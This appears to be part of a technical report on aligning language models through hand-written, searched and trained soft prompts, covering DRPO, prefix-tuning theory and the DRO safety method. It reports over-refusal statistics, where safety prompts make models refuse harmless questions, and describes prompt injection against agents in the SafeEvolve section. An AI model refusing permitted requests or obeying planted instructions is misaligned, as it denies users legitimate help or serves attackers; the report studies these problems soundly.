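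In the preprint, URIAL's average and all five of its separate scores for the Llama 3 base model are identical to those for the instruction-tuned Mistral. This is probably a copying error, so DRPO's lead of 0.10 on Llama 3 is uninformative. On the other six models, DRPO's lead ranges from 0.14 to 0.50. This comparison between a searched prompt and one that experts wrote for the same purpose is good evidence for premise 3.

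Singla and colleagues also claim, including in the abstract of the published version, that DRPO lets base models outperform their tuned counterparts. This is true of Mistral and Llama 2 if the tuned model has only a basic prompt, but not of Llama 3, the newest of the three, where the base model scored 3.88 with DRPO and the tuned model scored 4.07 without it. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern with URIAL. When both versions use DRPO, the two Mistral models tie and the tuned Llama models score higher than their base versions.

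### What produced the gain

Much of DRPO's lead over URIAL is in depth and engagement.

| Model | Helpfulness | Clarity | Factuality | Depth | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | +0.61 | +0.24 | +0.22 | +0.98 | +0.43 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat | +0.14 | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.61 | +0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | +0.06 | 0.00 | −0.03 | +0.53 | +0.13 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +0.37 | +0.15 | +0.12 | +0.63 | +0.47 |

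On the tuned Llama 3, these two qualities account for nearly all of the improvement, and factuality fell slightly. A deeper and livelier reply may well be more useful, but that doesn't make it more honest or less harmful, and it may simply be longer. The search criteria included all five tested qualities, and one version of GPT-4 Turbo guided the search while another scored the results, so DRPO was optimising for something very close to the final test. In the maths experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues, the judge preferred chatty answers that were more often wrong, which is a reason to want human ratings before trusting a gain in engagement.

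The comparison can't show whether DRPO makes models safer. The benchmark has 200 further requests for testing safety, but Singla and colleagues did not report those scores because every method did well on them. They take this as a good sign, though it also means the test was too easy to distinguish between the methods.

The examples contribute more to the gain than the searched system prompt does. When the researchers replaced the searched prompt with a basic one and kept the examples, the Mistral base model fell only from 4.06 to 4.04, Llama 2 from 4.23 to 4.17, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 4.55 to 4.42. Removing the examples lowered scores more. The tuned Mistral dropped to 3.67, almost exactly its score with only a basic prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo still scored 4.34, so the searched instructions helped more on a stronger model.

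DRPO's examples differ from URIAL's in two ways. GPT-4 Turbo rewrote them, and DRPO picks a suitable pair for each request, while URIAL uses the same three for every request. In Han's earlier work with retrieved examples, choosing similar ones beat choosing at random by a wide margin. Some of DRPO's lead may therefore come from matching examples to requests, which a developer could also do with hand-written examples.

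The more elaborate parts of the search made little difference on the tuned Mistral. Beam search scored 4.06, compared with 4.02 for both greedy search and sampling 120 prompts without building on earlier ones. Using fixed criteria to search for the system prompt also scored 4.02. Flexible criteria mattered more for improving the examples, where the average fell to 3.86 without them.

DRPO also depends on more human work than its description as free of human supervision suggests. The prompt it found for Mistral tells the model that it has no internet access, can't take physical actions and should avoid harmful requests, but Singla and colleagues had instructed the proposing model to mention all three. The Mistral prompt's warning against repetition is a better example of something the search found on its own, since the prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo advises against jargon instead. People also wrote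 the 14 criteria and three of the original examples, and the researchers checked the finished prompts for problems.

### Rewriting the user's request

A standing prompt is the same for every request. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, instead trained a small model to rewrite each request before the main model receives it. (In this report's terms the program edits the request and not the prompt, but the aim is the same.)

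The researchers collected about 14,000 requests, each with one reply that a person or an AI had preferred and one that they had not. ChatGPT compared the two replies and rewrote the request to ask for whatever made the preferred one better. For instance, if the better reply to "How do I ask for a raise?" had included a sample script, the new request might ask for one. The researchers then trained Llama-2-7B-chat to produce the rewritten request from the original alone. Unlike GEPA or DRPO, the method does no searching after this training, and the same rewriter can rewrite requests for any model.

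GPT-4 judged replies to the original and rewritten requests on four test sets. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the win rate for replies to rewritten requests exceeded their loss rate by an average of 22.0 percentage points, compared with 10.1 for GPT-4 and 8.8 for Claude 2. With rewriting, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model beat the 70-billion model without rewriting by 11.9 points, but the 7-billion model lost to it by 7.1. The gains were largest on open-ended questions, where rewriting made answers more comprehensive.

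These results compare rewritten prompts with whatever the user typed, so they bear more on premise 2 than on premise 3. People who write vague requests can evidently benefit from a program that adds detail to them. But the rewriter learned what raters tend to prefer overall, not what a particular user values, so it might add a request for a thorough list of pros and cons when the user wanted two blunt sentences. Cheng and colleagues also trained it only on single exchanges and left longer conversations for later work.

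### How close prompting can come to fine-tuning

*Align-Pro* (Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) analyses a similar set-up mathematically. A model called the prompter turns the user's input x into a new input x′, and a frozen model then answers x′. The paper examines how much worse this can be than fine-tuning the frozen model itself.

Let R(x, x′) be the average reward for the frozen model's answers to x′, judged as answers to x. The prompter ρ gives each possible x′ a probability, and training aims to maximise

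E[ R(x, x′) ] − λ D_KL( ρ ‖ ρ₀ )

where ρ₀ is the prompter before optimisation and λ sets the penalty for moving away from it. The best solution is

ρ*(x′ | x) = ρ₀(x′ | x) · exp( R(x, x′) / λ ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimised prompter therefore favours wordings with high rewards. With λ = 0.1, a wording that earns 0.8 gains a factor of e², or about 7.4, over one that earns 0.6.

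If J is the average reward, π* the fine-tuned model, π_F the frozen one and π̃ the frozen model together with the best prompter, the theorem is

J(π*) − J(π̃) ≤ r_max E[ d_TV( π*(·|x), π_F(·|x) ) ] + r_max E[ d_TV( π_F(·|x), π_F(·|x′) ) ] − λ E[ D_KL( ρ* ‖ ρ₀ ) ]

Here r_max is the largest possible reward, and x′ in the second term comes from ρ₀. The total variation distance d_TV is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The first term measures how far the frozen model is from the fine-tuned one, and no prompter can change it. The second measures how much the original prompter's rewording alters the answers. The third reflects the gain from optimisation.

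The third term follows from a short argument. Since ρ* is the best choice, it must do at least as well on the objective as ρ₀, which pays no penalty. So

E[ R under ρ* ] ≥ E[ R under ρ₀ ] + λ D_KL( ρ* ‖ ρ₀ )

An ideal search never ends with a lower average reward than its starting prompts had. If those prompts were hand-written, premise 3 would be true almost by definition.

But the theorem assumes that the reward captures what people value, and that the prompter and the fine-tuned model are both exact optima. A real search uses an imperfect judge and a limited number of examples, and it tries only a tiny share of the possible wordings. Any of these limits can result in a worse prompt than the one the search began with.

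The bound may also be loose. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the three terms are 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, the theorem guarantees only that prompting falls short of fine-tuning by at most 0.45, and the real gap could be far smaller. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that moving the prompter a limited distance from ρ₀ can be enough to match fine-tuning. This would follow if the third term grew large enough to cancel the other two, but the theorem does not ensure this. Making λ very small lets the prompter move further, but if the set of possible wordings is finite, λ times the distance then shrinks towards zero.

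The first term fits the experiments fairly well. The guarantee is tight for a chat model that already behaves much as its developer wants. It is weak for a base model far from its tuned version, and a prompt may or may not be enough to make that model behave like the tuned one.

### A search that did not help

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, May 2026) reported a case where automatic search failed on a task about values. The researchers wanted models to give advice that matched the values the models claimed to hold. A model read a dilemma, marked each of Schwartz's ten values as something the advice should encourage (+1), discourage (−1) or treat neutrally (0), and then wrote advice to the user. Two judge models labelled the values in that advice on the same scale, and the researchers compared the two sets of labels with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores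 for the three labels.

The researchers wrote one prompt for answering directly and another for reasoning in four steps first. They then used MIPROv2, running in DSPy, to search for better instructions, scoring them by macro-F1. GPT-4o mini both wrote the new prompts and gave the advice.

| Task | Hand-written prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Direct advice | 0.4273 | 0.3848 |
| Advice after reasoning | 0.3759 | 0.3762 |

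For direct advice, the optimised prompt did worse, and the average distance between stated and expressed values rose from 0.180 to 0.194 on a scale from 0 to 1. For advice after reasoning, the search made a negligible difference. Rakshit and colleagues kept their own prompts for the rest of the study.

The search used only 25 dilemmas, and the researchers tested the resulting prompt on another 25. The search considered 10 candidates over 12 trials and scored them on batches of four dilemmas, so a single odd dilemma could easily have changed which prompt won. The test is also noisy. Scores for advice after reasoning had a standard deviation of nearly 0.10 between dilemmas, so an average over 25 dilemmas has a standard error of about 0.02. If the direct answers varied as much, a drop of 0.04 is suggestive but could still be chance.

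Other features of the study may also limit how far its results generalise. MIPROv2 is a weaker program than GEPA, which beat it in every comparison of average scores that Agrawal and colleagues ran. In this study, MIPROv2 also received only a numerical score for each answer, with no written explanation. The researchers who wrote the prompts by hand knew exactly what they were measuring. The target was the model's own stated values, which may differ from the user's.

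Still, a small team might well run this kind of search, and the task is much closer to personal values than DRPO's. The search produced no benefit. An ideal optimiser would at least have kept the original prompt, but a program that selects prompts using only a few examples can replace a good prompt with one that happened to do well on those examples.

Rakshit and colleagues had more success checking each reply. In their best version, one program labels the values in a draft, another compares them with the stated values and plans a repair, and a third rewrites the draft. The new draft replaces the old one only if it scores at least as well. On about 500 dilemmas with GPT-4o, up to two rounds of this process raised macro-F1 from 0.451 to 0.577. The same judges guided the rewriting and marked the results, so some of that gain could be an artefact. But in blind comparisons, people also preferred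 the rewritten replies in 65% of the cases where they had a preference. The drawback is that every reply needs several extra model calls, while a prompt search happens once.

### Safety prompts for agents

The programs described so far evaluate a model by what it writes. An agent also reads web pages, sends email or runs code, and a safety prompt has to cover those actions. A user may ask an agent for something harmful, or an attacker may plant an instruction in a web page that the agent reads during a harmless task.

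Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvolve*, adapted the search loop to such agents. Their program runs an agent on a set of tasks and sorts the failures by type, such as obeying a planted instruction or going round in circles. It then edits one thing at a time, either the safety prompt or one part of a library of written procedures called skills. The old and new versions run on the same tasks. The program accepts the edit only if

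J(new) ≥ J(old) + δ

where J is the average reward and δ is the smallest improvement that counts. A separate check rejects any edit that makes the agent less safe, less useful on harmless tasks or worse at using its tools. The program stores each accepted edit with the evidence for it, so a developer can see why a line is there and remove it.

The reward depends on the type of task. On a harmless task it is U, a score for getting the job done. On a harmful request it is S, a score for avoiding the danger. When an attacker has planted an instruction, the agent should ignore the attacker and still finish the job, so the reward combines the two:

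R = λ_U U + λ_S S + λ_US U S

The last term gives extra credit for doing both. For example, a new line telling the agent to ignore all instructions on web pages would stop many attacks, but the agent might then fail when a user asks it to follow an installation guide. The harmless tasks are included to detect such failures.

With the small open model Qwen3.5-4B, the attack success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark fell from 2.37% to 0.79%, while success on harmless tasks rose from 59.79% to 61.86%. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, the refusal rate rose from 28.98% to 83.83%. However, these results come from the complete system, which also trains the model's weights to use the evolved prompt and skills, so they don't measure how much a searched safety prompt would achieve on a frozen model. Mao and colleagues expect the prompt alone to achieve less, because a weak model may not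 follow elaborate instructions reliably and the instructions' influence can fade over a long series of actions.

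## How soft prompts and prefix-tuning work

A program that searches for wordings must use trial and error, because it can't adjust a word like "refuse" by a tiny amount to improve the score. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that finding the best text prompt of a limited length is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Soft prompts replace the words with numbers, which a program can adjust by tiny amounts.

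### From words to vectors

A model turns tokens into vectors using a table called the embedding matrix, which has one vector for every token in its vocabulary. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096 has a table of 32,000 vectors, each with 4,096 numbers. If the prompt is "Refuse harmful requests" and each word is one token, the model looks up three vectors and passes them to its first layer. The layers process a vector the same way whether or not it came from the table.

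A developer can therefore skip the table and supply m vectors directly. For a request with n tokens, the first layer receives

[s₁, …, s_m, E(x₁), …, E(x_n)]

where E(x) is the table's vector for token x and s₁ to s_m are the soft prompt S. The vectors in S can take any values, so they need not match any word.

Given example requests x and the replies y that the model should give, training looks for the S that maximises

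J(S) = Σ log p_θ( y_t | S, x, y₁, …, y_(t−1) )

summed over every token of every reply. The model's weights θ stay fixed, so each step of gradient descent changes only S:

S ← S + η ∇J(S)

Here ∇J(S) lists how much J would rise for a small increase in each number in S, and η sets the size of the step. Suppose a user asks how to kill a frozen computer process and the desired reply begins with "Open". If the model gives that token a probability of 0.2, the token contributes ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61 to J. If training raises the probability to 0.7, the contribution rises to −0.36.

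### Prompt tuning and prefix-tuning

Researchers introduced two versions of this idea in early 2021. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) trained vectors only at the input, as described above, and let the model compute the activations in later layers from them.

*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) trained vectors inside every layer. In each layer, an attention mechanism lets a token draw information from the tokens before it. For each token, the layer computes a key vector, which helps determine how much attention the token receives, and a value vector, which carries the information it passes on. Prefix-tuning adds m extra keys and m extra values to each layer and trains them directly.

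With m positions, width d and L layers, the sizes are

prompt tuning: m × d

prefix-tuning: 2 × L × m × d

For 20 positions, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, a soft prompt at the input has 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 numbers. A prefix has 2 × 32 × 20 × 4,096 = 5,242,880, or 64 times as many. A model of this shape has roughly 7 billion weights, so even the prefix is under 0.1% of its size. (Many newer models share keys and values between parts of a layer, which makes the prefix smaller.)

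Li and Liang suggested that a company could keep a separate prefix for each user, trained only on that user's data. At two bytes per number, the prefix above takes about 10.5 megabytes, so a million users would need about 10.5 terabytes. A large company could afford that much storage, but getting enough good examples from each user would be much harder.

### The first results

Li and Liang tested prefix-tuning mainly on turning tables of facts into sentences. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with descriptions that people wrote. On restaurant descriptions, GPT-2 Medium, a model of 345 million parameters, scored 69.7 with a prefix of about 250,000 numbers and 68.2 with the whole model fine-tuned. On news summaries, which they tested with a different model, prefix-tuning did slightly worse than fine-tuning. Training vectors only at the input scored at most 62.2 on the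 restaurant task, which suggested that the vectors at later layers were necessary.

The prefix's starting values mattered when there was little data. Random values gave low and erratic scores. The activations that the model computes for real words worked much better, even when the words were irrelevant, such as "elephant". Relevant words such as "summarization" did slightly better still.

Lester and colleagues found that the extra layers and the choice of starting values matter less in a large enough model. They tested T5 models of five sizes on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. Prompt tuning did worse than fine-tuning on the smaller models but matched it on the largest, which had 11 billion parameters. On that model, starting from random values worked as well as starting from real words, and even a single trained vector gave strong results. Most of the smaller models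 needed more than one vector, but using more than 20 added little.

Lester and colleagues also reported that a soft prompt on T5-Large beat text prompts on GPT-3, a model over 220 times larger. This isn't the comparison that premise 3 requires, because the models were different and the soft prompt had learned from a full labelled dataset, while GPT-3 had only the few examples that fit in its prompt. They also tested GPT-3's text prompts on T5. The prompts worked far worse there than on GPT-3 models of similar size, but they weren't written for T5.

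### Inside one attention head

A layer's attention mechanism consists of several heads, each of which gathers information separately. For the token it is processing, a head computes a query vector q and compares it with the key k_j of each available token j. The attention weight on that token is

a_j = exp(q·k_j) / Z_C, where Z_C = Σ exp(q·k_j)

(This leaves out a constant scaling factor.) The head's output is the weighted average of the values, o_C = Σ a_j v_j, where C stands for content, meaning the request and the reply so far.

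Now add a prefix with keys k′_i and values v′_i, and let Z_P = Σ exp(q·k′_i). The prefix and the content share one denominator, so the output becomes

o = [ Σ exp(q·k_j) v_j + Σ exp(q·k′_i) v′_i ] / (Z_C + Z_P)

The first sum equals Z_C × o_C. The second equals Z_P × o_P, where o_P is the output the head would give if it could attend only to the prefix. Therefore

o = (1 − λ) o_C + λ o_P, where λ = Z_P / (Z_C + Z_P)

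He, Ma and colleagues (2021) derived this form in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*. The prefix mixes a new vector into the head's output, and λ is the share of the head's attention that goes to the prefix.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) showed in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that a prefix scales the weight on each content token from a_j to (1 − λ) a_j. The factor is the same for every content token, so the ratios between their weights cannot change. The following example, for the request about the frozen process, is invented.

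| Token | exp(q·k) | Weight without prefix | Weight with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| kill | 6 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| frozen | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| process | 3 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Whole prefix | 10 | none | 0.50 |

Suppose the model refuses this request because the head puts so much weight on "kill". A prefix in this layer can't make the head put more weight on "process" than on "kill". It can only reduce both weights and add a vector that makes later layers more likely to answer. Fine-tuning can change how the layer computes its queries and keys, so it could make the head put more weight on "process".

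### Eliciting behaviour and teaching it

Petrov and colleagues concluded that a prefix can draw out skills a model already has but can't teach it a task that needs new attention patterns. They tested this on very small models that processed short lists of numbers.

| What the model had learned | Task for the prefix | Accuracy with the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting in ascending order | Sorting in descending order | 0% |
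| Four tasks: sorting either way, adding 1, adding 2 | Any one of the four | 90% to 98% |
| The same four tasks, in a deeper model | Sorting in ascending order and adding 1 | 93% |
| The same four tasks, in a deeper model | Counting how often each number occurs | 1% |

Fine-tuning taught the first model to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, so the model could learn the task. The number of trained parameters doesn't explain the failures either. On the counting task, LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights, reached 92% on a four-layer model, while a prefix with the same number of trained parameters scored 0%.

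T5, a similar example at a larger scale, was originally trained to fill gaps in text, with every output starting with a special marker. Fine-tuning easily changes this behaviour, but with soft prompts, several mid-sized T5 models never produced a valid answer on many of the tasks. Lester and colleagues got reliable results only after training the models further on ordinary text.

This suggests that soft prompts should work best for eliciting value-aligned behaviour that the model is already capable of. A soft prompt should be able to make a model decline dangerous requests politely more often if it sometimes does so already, but is unlikely to teach a model to tell a security test from an attack if it has never learned the difference. Petrov and colleagues applied the same reasoning to attacks. If prompts can't create new abilities, then prompts that get a safety-trained model to misbehave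 show that its training hid the harmful abilities without removing them.

None of this is a reason to prefer hand-written prompts, because a text prompt also supplies keys and values to every layer. The formula for λ therefore applies to it too, and its keys and values are more constrained than those of a prefix.

### Where the attention result stops applying

This result holds when a single layer receives the same input with and without the prefix. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that a prefix in a lower layer changes the queries, keys and values in the layers above. Over 32 layers, a prefix could have a large indirect effect on which words the model attends to. Petrov and colleagues showed that such effects are more restricted than those of fine-tuning, but left open how far their findings apply to large models.

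Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, found that prefixes substantially change attention patterns in large models, but prefix-tuning still performed badly. On BigBench tasks, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model reached 21.3% accuracy with prefix-tuning and 67.4% with LoRA. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B reached 52.0% with prefix-tuning and 61.4% with LoRA. These models learned from only one example per class, and Wang and colleagues were proposing a replacement for prefix-tuning, so the gap might be narrower under other conditions.

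They attributed the weakness to λ. If every position had the same attention score, a 20-position prefix would get 17% of the attention with a 100-token request, but only 0.2% in a 10,000-token conversation. Training can raise the prefix's scores, but the prefix may then draw too much attention away from short requests. This trade-off might also help explain why hand-written system prompts can lose their effect over a conversation, as they did in the tests by Liscio and colleagues.

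*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves that a single attention layer with random weights can approximate a very broad class of functions if it has a suitable soft prompt. The prompt in the proof works like a lookup table. Its vectors represent sample inputs with their correct outputs, and the attention mechanism averages the outputs for the samples closest to the query. This needs no new pattern of attention among the words of a request, so the result is compatible with that of Petrov and colleagues, although the two seem to conflict.

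We also can't infer much from such proofs about what a short soft prompt can do in practice. Hsu and Lai's construction needs longer prompts, larger numbers or a wider model as the approximation gets harder. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) calculates that an earlier construction would need more than 10^(10^640) neurons to memorise two short input-output pairs.

### Whether the best soft prompt must win

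There is a simple argument that soft prompts have to be at least as good as text prompts. Take any text prompt of m tokens and look up its vectors in the embedding matrix. Those vectors are themselves a soft prompt of length m, and the model responds to them exactly as it does to the text. The set of soft prompts therefore includes every text prompt of the same length. If L_train is the average error on the training examples, then

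min L_train over soft prompts ≤ min L_train over text prompts

A prefix can reproduce the effect of any soft prompt by using the keys and values that the model would compute from that prompt, so the best prefix must do at least as well as the best soft prompt.

In LLaMA-7B, a single soft vector can elicit more different outputs than a single token can. Petrov and colleagues tried each of the 32,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary as a one-token prompt and got 24,426 different completions. When they varied a single soft vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token outputs, and their search was not exhaustive.

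Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, compared the best text prompt with a soft prompt on a task small enough to check every possibility. They trained small networks to predict coin flips, with a new coin of random bias for each sequence, then looked for six-position prompts that would prepare a network for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. An ideal predictor that has seen h heads in six flips gives the next head a probability of

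(h + 1) / 8

This value can be 0.125 or 0.25 but never 0.2, so none of the 64 possible text prompts is exactly right. A soft prompt of six vectors reached the best possible performance.

Soft prompts still had limits. When each sequence could come from either of two coins, one that landed heads 20% of the time and one that did so 80% of the time, no prompt of either kind was optimal. Lengthening the soft prompt to 25 vectors didn't help, but fine-tuning the model's weights did.

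The argument is valid but doesn't establish premise 3, because it compares only prompts of equal length. A 20-vector soft prompt can't contain the URIAL prompt, which has 1,011 tokens. A soft prompt long enough to contain it would have 1,011 × 4,096 = 4,141,056 numbers on a model with 4,096-dimensional embeddings.

Gradient descent may not find the best soft prompt. Li and Liang found that training prefixes directly was unstable, so they generated the prefix from a smaller set of numbers during training. A developer can reduce the risk of ending up with a poor prompt by starting from the vectors of a good hand-written one and keeping whichever version scores best on the training data. The result will then score at least as well on that data as the original text.

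The larger problem is that a good training score doesn't guarantee good behaviour on new requests. For any prompt,

L_new = L_train + (L_new − L_train)

The argument guarantees only that the best soft prompt has the smallest first term. A soft prompt with enough parameters can fit accidental features of the training examples, which makes the second term larger. Li and Liang saw this happen when they lengthened prefixes beyond a certain point. Training error fell, but test results got slightly worse.

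A standard bound from statistics shows how much harder it is to guarantee good results with so many possible prompts. If a developer picks from N prompts using n randomly chosen requests, then with 95% probability

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √( (ln N + ln 20) / 2n )

With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are N = 32,000²⁰ possible text prompts of 20 tokens, so ln N is about 207. With 1,000 requests, the margin is 0.32. A soft prompt of 81,920 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, has 2^1,310,720 possible values, so ln N is about 909,000. With the same 1,000 requests, the margin is about 21, which is meaningless because an error rate can't exceed 1. The developer would need about 4.3 million requests to bring the margin back to 0.32.

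Yu and colleagues proved that the number of examples needed for a text prompt's score to carry over to new requests grows roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. This is a worst-case guarantee, so a prompt may need fewer examples in practice. Soft prompts often do far better than a crude bound like this suggests. Lester and colleagues trained one on questions about Wikipedia articles and tested it on questions about textbooks, where it scored 66.8, compared with 54.3 for a fine-tuned model. This is good evidence that soft prompts can overfit less than fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that they generalise better than text prompts.

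Genewein and colleagues expect soft prompts to beat text prompts on large models if there is enough training data. Their coin experiment used 256,000 sequences. A team with a few hundred labelled requests about suicide or weapons has far less data, and there may be only a handful of examples of a single user's values.

### What training requires

Gradient descent requires access to the model's internal calculations, because the software has to feed vectors into the model, run it, and trace the error back through every layer to the prompt. Freezing the weights saves the work of updating and storing them, but the developer still needs a computer that can run the whole model and calculate the gradients.

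Training also needs a signal that tells good replies from bad ones. In the original methods, this was a set of requests with correct outputs. Xu, Chen and Chen (2026), in *How You Begin is How You Reason*, used reinforcement learning on maths problems instead, so they needed only a way to check the final answer. If R(x, y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the basic aim is to maximise

E[ R(x, y) ], with y generated by the frozen model given S and x

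One method trains several soft prompts at once, starting from text prompts that GPT-5.4 wrote to suggest different ways of reasoning. An extra reward encourages each prompt to produce a recognisably different kind of solution. Across three model sizes, the method improved on standard reinforcement learning by up to 11.6% when the model had four attempts at each problem.

A developer could use the same approach for values by replacing the answer checker with a judge model. Nobody would have to write example replies, but training would fit the soft prompt to whatever the judge scores highly, including a chatty style if the judge favours one. Maths doesn't need a judge model because a program can check the answer.

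Access is a further obstacle with closed models, whose weights the provider keeps private. To train a soft prompt on one, a developer would need the provider either to run the training or to accept vectors and return gradients. Using the finished prompt would also require an interface that accepts vectors. Petrov and colleagues mention calls for companies to let customers supply prefixes in place of text prompts. If an interface accepts only text, a developer can use a hand-written or searched prompt, but not a soft one.

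## Learned soft prompts compared with hand-written safety prompts

A developer with an open model and enough computing power can train a safety prompt instead of writing one. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct test of whether this works better in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*. They turned hand-written safety prompts into vectors, trained the vectors, and compared them with the original text on eight chat models of about 7 billion parameters each. The best of the trained prompts made the models safer and caused fewer needless refusals than the original text. But most of the gain came from a few models where the original text had worked badly, and a different way of training the same vectors did much worse.

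### What a safety prompt changes inside a model

Zheng and colleagues first asked why hand-written safety prompts work. A prompt might help a model recognise harmful requests, or the model might already recognise them and the prompt might only make it more likely to refuse.

To find out, the researchers had ChatGPT write 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions of similar length, with the same verbs. For example, one pair was about how to dispose of evidence after a crime and how to dispose of recyclable materials. The researchers recorded each model's last-layer activations at the final input token, just before the model starts its reply. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to map these activations from thousands of dimensions to two.

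With no safety prompt, the harmful and harmless questions already formed largely separate groups on this map. Adding a safety prompt shifted both groups, usually towards the region where the model refuses, without noticeably separating them further. So the models could already distinguish these harmful questions from the harmless ones, and the prompts made them more likely to refuse in general. Llama 2's official safety prompt raised the Llama 2 chat model's refusal rate on the harmless questions from 4% to 21%.

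These rates can be much higher than the share of replies that failed. The researchers sampled 20 replies to each question, and their counts show that they treated a question as a failure if even one reply failed. In the case that produced the 21% rate, Llama 2 refused in only 112 of its 2,000 replies to harmless questions, or 5.6%. By this method, a model that gives a harmful reply 1% of the time would have an expected score of 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

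The finding helps explain why the Harvard student's safety prompts made commercial models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. It also suggests that a better aim for training is to make models more likely to refuse harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones.

### The training objective

Zheng and colleagues built this aim into Directed Representation Optimization (DRO). It starts from the vectors of a hand-written prompt and adjusts them while the model stays frozen. For a given request, let x₀ be the activations with the original prompt and x_θ the activations with the trained one.

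A function g first reduces the activations to four numbers. The researchers then fit a simple formula to the refusals they have observed:

f_r(x) = w_r · g(x) + b_r

A higher f_r means that the model is more likely to refuse, and the weights w_r give the "refusal direction". If d = f_r(x_θ) − f_r(x₀) is the change that training has made to this score, the main term of the loss is

L_r = −l log σ(d) − (1 − l) log(1 − σ(d))

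where l is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). At the start d is 0, so the loss is ln 2, or 0.69, for every request. If the new vectors raise the refusal score by 2, the loss falls to 0.13 for a harmful request but rises to 2.13 for a harmless one. Gradient descent therefore moves the two kinds of request in opposite directions.

The next term, L_h, has the same form but replaces the refusal score with a score for how harmful the request appears to the model. It is meant to preserve the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

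The last term protects everything else. The four numbers capture only a small part of the activations, and training could spoil the rest without affecting L_r or L_h. If U contains all the remaining directions and n is the number of activations, the penalty is

L_U = ‖Uᵀ(x_θ − x₀)‖² / n

and the complete loss is

L = L_r + L_h + 0.001 L_U

DRO adjusts the model's state before the model starts its reply, and its loss doesn't depend on the reply's wording. It therefore doesn't need the example replies that ordinary prompt tuning learns from. The researchers sample some replies to locate the refusal direction, but after that DRO needs only requests labelled harmful or harmless.

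### Average results

In the main comparison, the researchers started from Llama 2's official safety prompt and trained two sets of vectors on the same 200 questions. They trained one set with DRO and the other with ordinary prompt tuning, which raised the probability of good sampled replies and lowered that of bad ones.

They then tested each prompt on 100 harmful questions from the MaliciousInstruct benchmark and 100 harmful instructions from the AdvBench benchmark, neither of which they had used in training. To measure general usefulness, they had a judge model compare replies to 100 ordinary requests with those of an older OpenAI model. The table gives averages over the eight models.

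| Prompt | Harmful compliance, MaliciousInstruct | Harmful compliance, AdvBench | Win rate on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 49.4% | 65.9% |
| Hand-written | 9.8% | 10.3% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary prompt tuning | 5.0% | 6.8% | 56.3% |
| DRO | 1.6% | 1.4% | 63.5% |

DRO also reduced refusals on a new set of 100 harmless questions, from 7.1% with the hand-written prompt to 2.0%. On these measures, premise 3 holds for DRO. On MaliciousInstruct, the hand-written prompt still accounted for 37.1 of the 45.3 percentage points of improvement over no prompt.

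The increase in win rate is too small to mean much. When DRO started from Mistral's official prompt instead, the win rate fell from 63.0% to 61.8%, and with a shortened version of the Llama 2 prompt it fell from 62.6% to 59.6%. So DRO reduced general usefulness little or not at all, while ordinary prompt tuning lowered the win rate by about six points in the main comparison.

The over-refusal result comes from an easy test. The researchers dropped any pair of questions whose harmless question GPT-3.5 refused, then removed more by hand. The discarded questions included how to cheat on a crossword and how to get important documents past a security checkpoint. The researchers collected the 100 test questions the same way, so the 2.0% does not measure how DRO handles requests that sound suspicious.

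### Results by model

The averages hide large differences. This table gives harmful compliance on MaliciousInstruct, with the models in order of how badly the hand-written prompt did.

| Model | No prompt | Hand-written | Prompt tuning | DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral v0.1 | 77% | 31% | 10% | 3% |
| Orca 2 | 70% | 22% | 2% | 1% |
| Vicuna v1.5 | 51% | 10% | 7% | 2% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 77% | 9% | 9% | 3% |
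| Mistral v0.2 | 30% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| CodeLlama | 3% | 2% | 7% | 1% |
| Llama 2 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| OpenChat 3.5-1210 | 66% | 1% | 3% | 1% |

Mistral v0.1 and Orca 2 account for three-quarters of DRO's gain over the hand-written prompt. With DRO, the last four models each carried out at most one fewer harmful request out of 100. The gain is even more concentrated on AdvBench, where nearly 80% of it came from Mistral v0.1, whose compliance fell from 62% to 6%.

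For Llama 2 and CodeLlama, which had already had a lot of safety training, the benefit of DRO was less over-refusal. Llama 2 refused 19% of the new harmless questions with the hand-written prompt and 5% with DRO, while CodeLlama refused 22% and 7%.

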